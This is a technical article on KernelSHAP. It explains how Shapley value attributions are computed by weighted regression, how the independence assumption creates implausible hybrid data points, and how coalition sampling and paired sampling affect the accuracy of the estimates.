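# KernelSHAP and feature dependence: how independence-based Shapley estimates give weight to implausible data points

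## Shapley values for a single prediction

KernelSHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs, called features. Each feature gets a positive or negative number, its attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It works with any model because it only needs to feed in inputs and record outputs. The attributions are estimates of Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. KernelSHAP has a well-known weakness with features that are statistically related, such as a person's height and weight. It fills in missing values as if the features were unrelated, so it runs the model on combinations that hardly ever occur.

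### Dividing one prediction

Interpretable Machine Learning's *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, uses the example of a model that predicts a bicycle rental scheme's daily rentals from temperature, humidity and wind speed. On one cold day, at about 5 °C, the model predicts 2,573 rentals, which is 1,942 below its average prediction of 4,515 over all days. The problem is to determine how much of this shortfall is due to each feature.

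The model is a function f, the cold day is the explained instance x\*, and the prediction to be divided is f(x\*).

One way to explain the prediction is to start from the average, 4,515, and add the day's actual values one at a time, noting how the expected prediction changes. If temperature is added first, the expected prediction falls to 3,087, a drop of 1,428. If humidity and wind speed are added first, temperature lowers it from 4,450 to 2,573, a drop of 1,877. Temperature's share depends on the order, and nothing about the day makes one order more correct than another. The Shapley value is therefore the average of a feature's contributions over all possible orders.

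A coalition, written S, is a subset of features treated as known, with the remaining features treated as absent. The value function v(S) assigns a model output to each coalition. Both terms come from game theory, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the original setting with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S turn up for work that day. In the bicycle example, features replace the employees, and there are eight coalitions.

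| Known features | v(S), rentals |
|---|---|
| none | 4,515 |
| humidity | 4,635 |
| temperature | 3,087 |
| wind speed | 4,359 |
| temperature, humidity | 3,060 |
| wind speed, humidity | 4,450 |
| temperature, wind speed | 2,623 |
| all three | 2,573 |

Three features can become known in six orders. In two of them humidity comes first and raises the value by 120. In one order it comes second, after temperature, and lowers the value by 27. In another it comes second, after wind speed, and raises the value by 91. In the last two orders humidity comes last and lowers the value by 50. The six changes add up to 204, so humidity's Shapley value is their average, 34. The same calculation gives about −1,654 for temperature and −322 for wind speed, so most of the shortfall comes from the cold.

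For M features, the general formula for the Shapley value of feature j is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in value when feature j joins coalition S, and |S| is the number of features in S. In the fraction, |S|! is the number of ways to arrange the features that come before j, (M − |S| − 1)! is the number of ways to arrange those that come after it, and M! is the total number of orders. The fraction is therefore the probability that exactly the members of S precede j in a random order (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). With three features, the fraction equals 2/6 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 2/6 when S has two, which matches the count for humidity.

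The order in which features join makes no difference if the model is linear and the features are independent. Feature j then causes the same change whenever it joins, and its Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The order matters when features interact in the model or depend on one another in the data.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties of the Shapley value:

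- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, here 34 − 1,654 − 322 = −1,942.
- Symmetry: two features that cause the same change in every coalition receive the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies its attributions by that constant.

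Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that has all four properties, which is the main argument for using them. Because of efficiency, the attributions always explain how a prediction differs from an average over some population. In an example from Aas and colleagues, the model predicts a driver's chance of crashing a car. The attributions add up to the difference between that driver's predicted chance and the mean among everyone with a licence, so a different comparison group would produce different attributions for the same driver.

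Exact Shapley values take too much computation when a model has many features. Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so M features form 2^M coalitions, and the exact formula needs a value for every one. Three features need 8 values, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. Listing every order of the features would take even more computation, since ten features have about 3.6 million orders. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at around ten features, and Sarpong and Commey put it at around twenty. Many models have far more, so KernelSHAP uses a limited number of coalitions.

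### What a model does with a missing feature

We have not yet explained how to calculate the eight values in the table. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, and the bicycle model needs a temperature, a humidity and a wind speed for every prediction. To find v(S) for the coalition that contains only temperature, someone has to choose values for humidity and wind speed.

One option is to train a separate model for each coalition, which requires 2^M models. Chen and colleagues object that the result hardly explains the original model any more. Another option is to enter a fixed value such as zero, which is simple, but the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that has gender among its features. The attribution for gender was zero under one 0/1 coding and −10 under the opposite coding, although the two versions of the model were equivalent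 and the person was the same.

The missing values usually come from real cases, called the background data, which are often the training data or a sample of it. Combining the known values of x\* with one background row's values for the absent features produces a hybrid point. The model runs on many hybrid points, and the average of its outputs serves as v(S). With twenty features and 100 background rows, computing v(S) for every coalition takes about 105 million model runs for a single explanation.

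There are two ways to choose the fill-in values, and they lead to two definitions of v(S). Write S̄ for the absent features.

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x^*_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x^*_S,\,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x^*_S\bigr]$$

The symbol 𝔼 is an average over the fill-in values. The marginal value function, which some papers call interventional, draws values for the absent features without regard to the known ones. The conditional value function, also called observational, draws them from cases that share the known values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains that the conditional average uses only the rows of a data table that match x\* on the known features, while the marginal average uses every row and overwrites the known features with the values of x\*.

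Height and weight show what this means in practice. Suppose a model predicts walking speed from these two features, the explained instance is a man 200 cm tall who weighs 95 kg, and the background data hold four people:

| Height | Weight |
|---|---|
| 160 cm | 48 kg |
| 170 cm | 65 kg |
| 180 cm | 80 kg |
| 200 cm | 98 kg |

For the coalition in which only height is known, the marginal value function combines 200 cm with each of the four weights and counts the four hybrid points equally. The average fill-in weight is therefore about 73 kg, and one of the points is a two-metre person who weighs 48 kg. The conditional value function uses only the row with a height of 200 cm and fills in 98 kg. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses nearly the same example to warn about a related method that takes the same marginal average, noting that a weight under 50 kg is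 unrealistic for someone two metres tall.

The example also shows why people put up with the marginal version. It needs only the background rows, whereas the conditional version had just one matching row and would have had none for a height of 199.3 cm.

Each background row supplies values for all the absent features together. In the bicycle model, if temperature is known and humidity and wind speed are absent, their values come from the same day, so any relation between them is preserved. The marginal average ignores the relation between the absent features and the known ones.

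When the features are independent, the two definitions agree. Otherwise they generally give different Shapley values for the same prediction. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the conditional expectation, then assumed independence and used the marginal expectation to make it computable. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available packages and found that almost all compute only marginal values.

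Both versions have the four properties, but the properties describe the value function v, not the model f. Suppose a model uses weight and ignores height. Under the marginal value function, height receives zero attribution. Under the conditional one, it can receive a sizeable attribution, because learning that someone is tall changes their expected weight and therefore the expected prediction. The dummy property still holds, since height changes the value of a coalition.

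### Dependence and distance

Two features are dependent if knowing one changes what to expect of the other. Correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. Features with zero correlation can still be dependent in other ways. For example, electricity use may be high on both very cold and very hot days, so that its correlation with temperature is close to zero even though temperature predicts it very well.

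Weight among all adults follows a marginal distribution, while weight among adults who are 200 cm tall follows a conditional distribution, which is narrower and centered on a higher weight. The more strongly weight depends on height, the more the two distributions differ, and the more often a weight drawn from the marginal distribution is very unlikely under the conditional one.

A hybrid point made from such a draw lies off the data, meaning in a region of input space where real cases are very rare or absent. Checking one feature at a time will not reveal this, because 200 cm and 48 kg are both heights and weights that real people have. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard measure that takes the combination into account. For a point x, with μ the vector of feature averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together, it is

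$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the centre of the data, measured in units that are longer in directions where the data spread more widely. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. Someone two standard deviations above average in both is unusually large, but tall people also tend to be heavy, so the distance is only 2.1. Someone just one standard deviation above average in height and one below in weight has a distance of 3.2. SAS's *The geometry of multivariate versus univariate outliers* (2019) illustrates this with a diagram in which an observation that is extreme on each axis lies inside the ellipse surrounding the bulk of the data, while another that is ordinary on each axis lies outside it.

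Mahalanobis distance works best when the data form a single, roughly elliptical cluster. If they form two clusters, points between them can have a small Mahalanobis distance even though no real cases lie there.

Real data points can also lie far from most of the others. An example of such an outlying instance is a person who is two metres tall and very thin. The filling-in can produce a hybrid point with the same values, but that point may not correspond to any real person.

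### The two parts of KernelSHAP

Aas and colleagues divide KernelSHAP into two parts. The first takes the values v(S) as given and combines them into Shapley values, using a regression whose weights depend on coalition size. The second obtains the values v(S), which KernelSHAP does by taking the marginal average over background data. Chen and colleagues classify 24 algorithms by the same two aspects, how they remove features and how they keep the computation manageable.

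The assumption of independence enters only in the second part. The regression works equally well with conditional values, and Aas and colleagues kept it in their own method but replaced the rule that supplies its values. More computation can therefore remove only some of the errors. Running the regression on all 2^M coalitions removes the error from sampling a few of them, but every v(S) is still computed from the same hybrid points, including the two-metre person who weighs 48 kg.

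## The weighted regression that returns Shapley values

KernelSHAP finds Shapley values by fitting a simple model to the coalition values v(S). For the moment, take those values as given, whichever fill-in rule produced them. Each coalition has a mask z, a row of M zeros and ones in which z_j is 1 if feature j is known and 0 if it is absent. The model to fit is

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j z_j.$$

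This model is additive: knowing feature j adds φ_j to the output no matter which other features are known. Coalition values are rarely additive, so usually no set of coefficients matches all 2^M of them. The regression finds the coefficients that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors. With the right weights, these coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

### A game with three features

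Suppose three features have the coalition values in the middle column below. The right-hand column holds the values of the best-fitting additive model.

| Known features | v(S) | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 1, 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| all three | 9 | 9 |

The ordinary Shapley formula averages what each feature adds to each coalition. For feature 1 it gives

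$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(4-0)+\tfrac16(6-2)+\tfrac16(7-0)+\tfrac13(9-2)=5.5.$$

The same calculation gives 2 for feature 2 and 1.5 for feature 3, and the three add up to 9.

The regression gets there differently. It has to match the empty and full coalitions exactly, so φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 9. The other six coalitions have equal weights when there are only three features. Because the coefficients add up to 9, the fitted value for a pair is 9 minus the coefficient of the feature left out. The pair {2, 3}, for example, has a fitted value of 9 − φ₁ and a true value of 2, so its error is φ₁ − 7. Writing all six errors this way turns the total squared error into

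$$(\phi_1-4)^2+(\phi_1-7)^2+(\phi_2-2)^2+(\phi_2-2)^2+(\phi_3-0)^2+(\phi_3-3)^2.$$

Each coefficient now has two targets. For feature 1, they are 4, the amount it adds when no other feature is known, and 7, the amount it adds when all the others are known. The squared error is smallest when each coefficient is halfway between its two targets, which gives 5.5, 2 and 1.5. These happen to add up to 9, the required total. If they didn't, the regression would shift all three by the same amount.

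The additive model fits this game poorly. Its predictions for four of the six intermediate coalitions are off by 1.5 each, because feature 3 is worth nothing alone but adds 3 when feature 1 is known. The coefficients are still exactly the Shapley values, so a poor fit means that the features interact, not that the attributions are wrong.

### The Shapley kernel

With four or more features, equal weights no longer give Shapley values. Theorem 2 of Lundberg and Lee states the weights that do. A coalition with s of the M features gets the weight

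$$k(M,s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)},$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of size s. This is the Shapley kernel. The theorem also requires squared errors and no penalty on the coefficients.

With four features, each coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and each coalition of two has a weight of 1/8. The ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows quickly as features are added. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 1/10, while a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700.

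To see why very small and very large coalitions weigh most, it helps to rewrite the kernel as

$$k(M,s)=\frac{1}{M\binom{M-2}{s-1}}.$$

Only coalitions that contain exactly one of features i and j help determine how much more credit j receives than i. If a coalition of size s contains j but not i, its other s − 1 members come from the remaining M − 2 features. There are therefore C(M − 2, s − 1) such coalitions, which is the binomial coefficient in the rewritten formula. For each size, the kernel splits a total weight of 1/M equally among them. With 20 features, the one such coalition of size 1 has a weight of 1/20, while the 48,620 of size 10 share the same total.

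Each coalition size therefore has the same total influence on the comparison, and a single medium-sized coalition counts for little only because there are so many others of that size. The Shapley formula also gives each size equal weight, because a feature is equally likely to take any position in a random order and so equally likely to join a coalition of any size.

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are four features and v(S) is 12 when S contains feature 1 and at least one other feature, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 raises the value from 0 to 12 unless it comes first, which happens in a quarter of all orders, so its Shapley value is 9. The other three features share the remaining 3 equally. Other regressions give different answers:

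| Regression | Feature 1 | Each other feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel, ends matched exactly | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Equal weights, ends matched exactly | 9.75 | 0.75 | 12 |
| Equal weights, ends not matched | 10.5 | 1.5 | 15 |

The last row is also known in game theory as the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contributions over all coalitions of the other features, weighting each coalition equally. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Game* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2019) credits Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman with proving that the equal-weight regression without constraints produces it. Its attributions here add up to 15, although the total to divide is only 12.

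### Infinite weights at the two ends

For the empty coalition s is 0, and for the full coalition M − s is 0. In both cases the kernel divides by zero and the weight is infinite. Any error at either end, however small, would then make the total error infinite, so the fitted model has to match both values exactly. The infinite weights amount to two equations:

$$\phi_0=v(\varnothing),\qquad \phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j=v(\{1,\dots,M\}).$$

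In KernelSHAP, the first equation sets φ₀ to the average prediction over the background data, and the second is the efficiency property.

Software commonly handles the infinite weights in one of two ways. Lundberg and Lee use the equations to eliminate two of the unknowns, much as we replaced the sum of two coefficients with 9 minus the third in the three-feature game. Aas and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, replacing infinity with a large number such as a million, which makes the end values match almost exactly.

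The complete problem, which Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write in nearly the same form, is to minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<M}k(M,|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2$$

subject to the two equations above.

### Why the coefficients are Shapley values

The proof shows that the regression coefficients of any two features differ by the same amount as their Shapley values. The coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same total, so they must be identical.

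To shorten the formulas, let u(S) = v(S) − v(∅), and let T be the value of u for the full coalition. The coefficients φ₁ to φ_M then have to add up to T. A Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for minimising under a constraint, takes care of this condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each φ_j to zero gives M equations, the normal equations of the regression:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}A_{ji}\,\phi_i=b_j-\lambda.$$

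Here b_j is the sum of k(M,|S|)u(S) over all coalitions that contain j, except the full one. A_ji is the weighted sum of the mask products z_j z_i. Each product is 1 only when both features are in the coalition, so A_ji is the total weight of the coalitions that contain both j and i.

The kernel depends only on the size of a coalition, not on which features are in it. Every diagonal entry of A therefore has the same value, a, and every off-diagonal entry has the same value, c. This makes the equations easy to solve. Since the coefficients add up to T, the left-hand side is just (a − c)φ_j + cT. Subtracting the equation for feature i from the one for feature j removes both cT and λ:

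$$(a-c)(\phi_j-\phi_i)=b_j-b_i.$$

The difference a − c is the total weight of the coalitions that contain j but not i. As shown above, each coalition size from 1 to M − 1 contributes 1/M to that total, so a − c = (M − 1)/M.

On the right-hand side, coalitions that contain both features cancel. The rest come in pairs. Take any coalition R that contains neither i nor j, and let r be its size. Adding j to R gives one coalition and adding i gives another, and both have r + 1 members and therefore the same weight. Dividing by a − c gives

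$$\phi_j-\phi_i=\sum_{R}\frac{1}{(M-1)\binom{M-2}{r}}\bigl[v(R\cup\{j\})-v(R\cup\{i\})\bigr].$$

Now take the same difference using the Shapley formula. The value v(R ∪ {j}) appears twice. It appears in the Shapley value of j, as the value after j joins R, with weight r!(M − r − 1)!/M!. It also appears in the Shapley value of i, as the value before i joins R ∪ {j}, with a minus sign and weight (r + 1)!(M − r − 2)!/M!. Taking the difference adds the two weights together:

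$$\frac{r!\,(M-r-2)!}{M!}\bigl[(M-r-1)+(r+1)\bigr]=\frac{r!\,(M-r-2)!}{(M-1)!}=\frac{1}{(M-1)\binom{M-2}{r}}.$$

This is the weight in the regression formula. The value v(R ∪ {i}) gets the same weight with the opposite sign, and the terms for R alone and for R with both features cancel. The difference between any two features' regression coefficients therefore equals the difference between their Shapley values. Both sets add up to T, so the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

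In the three-feature game every weight is 1/3, which makes a = 1 and c = 1/3. The sums b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 17/3, 10/3 and 3, and their average is 4. The solution has a convenient form, which Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, give for any weights that depend only on coalition size. Each feature starts with an equal share of the total and then gains or loses according to how far its b_j lies from the average:

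$$\phi_j=\frac{T}{M}+\frac{b_j-\bar b}{a-c}.$$

For feature 1 this is 3 + (17/3 − 4)/(2/3) = 5.5. Features 2 and 3 come out at 2 and 1.5, as before.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, at the solution, the weighted errors of all the coalitions containing a given feature add up to the same total for every feature. In the three-feature game, the unweighted errors add up to −3 for each feature. If one feature's total were higher, its coalitions would be worth more, relative to the fit, than those of the other features, and shifting some credit to it would reduce the squared error.

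Papers scale the weights differently. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, leave out the factor M − 1, so their a − c equals 1/M. Covert and Lee rescale the weights to add up to 1. This makes every diagonal entry 1/2, because a coalition and its complement have equal weights, so a coalition drawn at random with these weights contains any given feature half of the time. Neither change affects the coefficients, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not move the minimum.

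### From cooperative games to LIME

Game theorists knew this regression long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Dragan, in *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, credits M. Keane with posing and solving the weighted problem in 1968. In 1988, Abraham Charnes, Boaz Golany, Keane and John Rousseau published a general solution for positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and showed that one choice of weights gives the Shapley value. Faigle and Grabisch, who recount this work, print that weight as the binomial coefficient M − 2 choose s − 1, but the correct weight is proportional to its reciprocal. The printed version would give medium-sized coalitions the most weight, and in the four-feature example above it would put feature 1 ahead of the others by 10 instead of 8.

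Lundberg and Lee reached the same result by a different route, and they note that they discovered the earlier work while preparing their paper. They started from LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME also explains a single prediction by using weighted regression to fit an additive model to masks. Its weights favour masks close to the full one because the aim is to describe how the model behaves near the explained instance. Its designers chose those weights by judgement rather than deriving them from properties that the attributions should have.

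In Theorem 2, Lundberg and Lee give the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. They plotted this Shapley kernel against earlier kernels for 15 features, which form 32,768 masks. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a coalition of one feature gets the same weight as a coalition of fourteen. LIME gives less weight to coalitions farther from the full mask, so the coalition of one gets much less weight than the coalition of fourteen.

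LIME's weights are also finite for the empty and full coalitions, so its fitted model need not match the prediction it should explain. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME can also violate consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

One of their examples shows how much the results of the two kinds of weighting can differ. A model gives a sickness score of 5 to a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 to a patient with both and 0 to a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. An extreme form of local weighting would ignore the patient with neither symptom. The additive model then fits the other three cases perfectly, and each symptom gets −3.

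Both answers are correct, but they describe different changes. Removing either symptom from this patient raises the score by 3. Adding both symptoms to a healthy person raises it by 2, or 1 each. Aas and colleagues describe the difference in similar terms, saying that LIME compares a prediction with the average over similar cases instead of over everyone.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the sickness score between the symptoms and, in a second story, to divide prize money among three men. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME. This is only modest evidence for the Shapley kernel, because the participants had to share out a total, which is what Shapley values are designed to do.

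### The kernel weights coalitions, not data points

The kernel's formula contains only M and s, so its weights do not depend on the data, the model or the explained instance. They therefore do not depend on whether an input is plausible, and they are not the reason KernelSHAP relies on implausible inputs.

In the walking-speed example, the kernel gives a weight of 1/2 to both the coalition in which only height is known and the one in which only weight is known. The two-metre person who weighs 48 kg is included before the regression, in the average that produces v(S) for the height coalition, and the regression uses only that average.

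Leaving the kernel out does not help either, because computing the Shapley values from the same marginal values by going through every order of the features gives exactly the same attributions.

Aas and colleagues write the solution as a matrix multiplied by the list of coalition values. The matrix depends only on the masks and their weights, so the same matrix works for every prediction the model makes. An error in a coalition value changes each attribution by a fixed multiple of that error. Suppose implausible hybrid points raise the value of {1, 3} in the three-feature game from 7 to 7.6. Features 1 and 3 then gain 0.1 each, and feature 2 loses 0.2. The attributions still add up to 9, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

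With many features, an error in the value of one medium-sized coalition has almost no effect. But dependence between features can distort a large share of the coalition values at once, and these errors may not cancel. Fitting the regression to every coalition requires as many coalition values as the ordinary Shapley formula, so KernelSHAP fits it to a sample of coalitions.

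## Choosing which feature subsets to evaluate, and how many

When KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions, its attributions contain sampling error, so two runs on the same prediction give slightly different results. The size of the error depends on how many coalitions KernelSHAP evaluates and how it picks them.

### The sampled regression

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute v for the empty and full coalitions. These values fix φ₀ and the total that the attributions have to add up to.
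2. Draw a coalition at random, with probability proportional to its Shapley kernel weight.
3. Compute v(S) for that coalition by running the model on its hybrid points, one for each background row.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n draws, then fit the additive model to them.

Step 2 can sample coalitions without listing them all. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes how the algorithm first draws a size s and then picks s features at random. The probability of drawing size s is proportional to the kernel weight times the number of coalitions of that size, and therefore to 1/(s(M − s)).

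The kernel weights do not appear in the regression itself because the draws already reflect them. A coalition with twice the weight comes up twice as often on average, and every draw counts equally. Covert and Lee give the solution in closed form. As in the proof above, u(S) is v(S) − v(∅), and T is the value of u for the full coalition. With z⁽ⁱ⁾ as the mask of the i-th draw, define

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z^{(i)}z^{(i)\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z^{(i)}\,u(z^{(i)}).$$

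The estimated attributions are then

$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-T}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right),$$

where the bold 1 is a column of ones. The term Â⁻¹b̂ is the ordinary least-squares fit, which ignores the required total. The rest of the formula spreads the gap between that fit's total and T over the features.

In the three-feature game from the previous section, the Shapley values are 5.5, 2 and 1.5. Suppose the sampled subsets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which have values 6, 7 and 2. The ordinary fit gives 5.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 7.5 instead of 9. The correction adds 0.5 to each, so the estimates are 6, 1 and 2.

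If the draws are {1}, {2} and {1, 3} instead, the estimates are 4, 2 and 3. They fit all three sampled values exactly and add up to 9, but the estimate for feature 1 is still 1.5 too low. A good fit to a small sample is therefore no evidence that the attributions are accurate.

### Why one evaluation informs every feature

A more direct method, based on the Shapley formula, is to pick a feature, draw a coalition without it, and evaluate the coalition with and without the feature. Each difference helps estimate only that feature's Shapley value, so 100 differences for each of twenty features take 4,000 evaluations.

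In the regression, every mask has an entry for every feature, so each evaluation affects all M estimates. If a coalition has a high value, the fit assigns more credit to its members and, because the total is fixed, less to the other features.

Another way to reuse evaluations is to split the Shapley formula into two averages, one over coalitions that contain the feature and one over coalitions that do not. Every evaluation is then used for every feature, but Musco and Witter note that the method tends to perform poorly because the two averages vary so much from sample to sample. Permutation sampling also reuses evaluations. It adds the features one at a time in a random order and records each change. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco point out in *PolySHAP* (2026) that direct methods like this use each evaluation for at most two features.

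### How large the error is

Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times on a single prediction from a census income dataset and compared the results with the true Shapley values, which they took from a run long enough to converge. They split the average squared error into variance, which measures how much the runs scatter around their own average, and squared bias, which measures how far that average lies from the true values. Nearly all of the error was variance. They found the same pattern for other predictions and in two more datasets.

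Covert and Lee had checked for bias because the formula multiplies two random quantities, Â⁻¹ and b̂, and the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. But Â depends only on the masks, so we can calculate its exact average, A, without running the model. Covert and Lee call the estimator that uses A in place of Â "unbiased KernelSHAP", and its average over many runs equals the exact Shapley values.

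The unbiased version is right on average but can be inaccurate in a single run. With the draws {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, it gives about 7.3, −1.7 and 3.3. The exact Shapley values are 5.5, 2 and 1.5, and the original version gets much closer to them with 4, 2 and 3. The unbiased version overestimates feature 1 because its exact matrix is based on the feature appearing in half of the draws, while here it appears in two of the three.

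Covert and Lee measured how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy, averaging over 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The table shows these numbers relative to the fastest version, which uses paired sampling.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
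| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without pairing, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain this in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* by showing that the main part of each estimator's error depends on the gap between v and a reference function. For the unbiased version, this function is zero, so all the variation in v adds noise. For the original, it is the best additive fit, so only the interactions between features add noise. If v is additive, the original is exact once it has sampled enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients.

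Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) showed in *Shapley Values* that the original estimator cannot be strictly unbiased, because there is always some chance that the draws repeat so often that the regression has no unique solution. This matters little in practice. They also proved that when the number of sampled coalitions, n, is large, the estimates follow a normal distribution around the Shapley values. Its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions. In a four-feature test with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, their formula accurately predicted the spread of the estimates even at 256 draws, the smallest size they tried.

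### When to stop

The 1/√n rate lets users decide during a run whether the sample is large enough. Covert and Lee, who had seen this rate in experiments but had not proved it, suggest computing separate estimates from small batches of m draws. The variance across these estimates, multiplied by m/n, gives the variance for the full sample of n draws. The run stops when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions.

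The same calculation predicts how long a run will take. Suppose that after 500 draws the largest standard deviation is 0.2 and the gap is 5, a ratio of 4%. Reducing the ratio to 1% requires a standard deviation a quarter as large, and therefore sixteen times as many draws, or 8,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, such forecasts were too high early on and improved as the run continued.

A threshold relative to the gap works well for finding the most important features but is less useful for judging small attributions. With a gap of 5, the 1% rule allows a standard deviation of 0.05, so an attribution estimated at 0.03 could easily have the wrong sign.

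The R package *kernelshap* returns exact values by default for up to eight features. With more features, it keeps sampling until the standard errors are small enough, according to ModelOriented's manual.

Such a rule needs accurate standard errors. In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, Aanes (2026) compared the standard errors that the R package shapr computes by resampling its own coalitions (the bootstrap) with the actual scatter of the estimates over 300 runs on life-expectancy data. With 5 features and 14 sampled coalitions, shapr's standard errors were sometimes a little too large. With 16 features and 400 coalitions, they were too small for most features, which could make a run stop too early. Aanes's own bootstrap, which accounts for the lack of repeated draws in his sampling scheme, came closer to the actual scatter in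 the 16-feature study.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition S together with its complement S̄, the features not in S. In the table above, pairing reduced the number of samples the original estimator needed by a factor of 9 on average.

Pairing helps because both evaluations provide a target for the same quantity, the total credit of the features in S. The first target is u(S). The second is T − u(S̄), the total minus the value of the other features. The two targets differ when features in S interact with features outside it.

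For S = {1} in the three-feature game, these are the targets of 4 and 7 from the previous section. The first leaves out the bonus of 3 for having features 1 and 3 together, and the second includes all of it. Their average, 5.5, includes half the bonus, as the Shapley value does, since it splits the bonus equally between the two features. The earlier sample of {1}, {2} and {1, 3} already contained the pair {2} and {1, 3}. Adding {2, 3} completes the pair with {1}, and the regression then returns the exact Shapley values of 5.5, 2 and 1.5.

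Mayer and Wüthrich proved that this works for any number of features if v contains no interactions among three or more of them. Any M − 1 coalitions with linearly independent masks, together with their complements, then give the exact Shapley values. With twenty features, that takes 38 evaluations, plus two for the empty and full coalitions.

Interactions among three features still cause sampling error. If S contains only one of the three, the average of the two targets gives that feature half of the bonus, while the Shapley value gives it a third. If S contains two of them, the average gives those two together half instead of two thirds. These errors cancel only over many draws.

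Fumagalli and colleagues found a more general explanation of why pairing works. Their method, PolySHAP, adds coefficients for groups of features to the regression, then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. They proved that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same attributions as PolySHAP with a coefficient for every pair of features, whatever interactions v contains. With 50 features, pairing therefore has the same effect as fitting 1,225 extra coefficients. Including larger groups made PolySHAP's estimates more accurate in their experiments. But covering every group of three among 50 features adds another 19,600 coefficients, and the regression needs more evaluations than coefficients.

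Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that, in large samples, n pairs are at least as accurate as n single coalitions, but n pairs take twice as many evaluations. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that pairing is not guaranteed to help when the number of evaluations is the same. For example, if the two targets always agree, the second evaluation adds nothing. In practice, unpaired sampling was worse on every dataset in that paper's comparison, which used a related regression method and 10,000 evaluations. Musco and Witter found that pairing reduced the squared error of their own estimator by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried.

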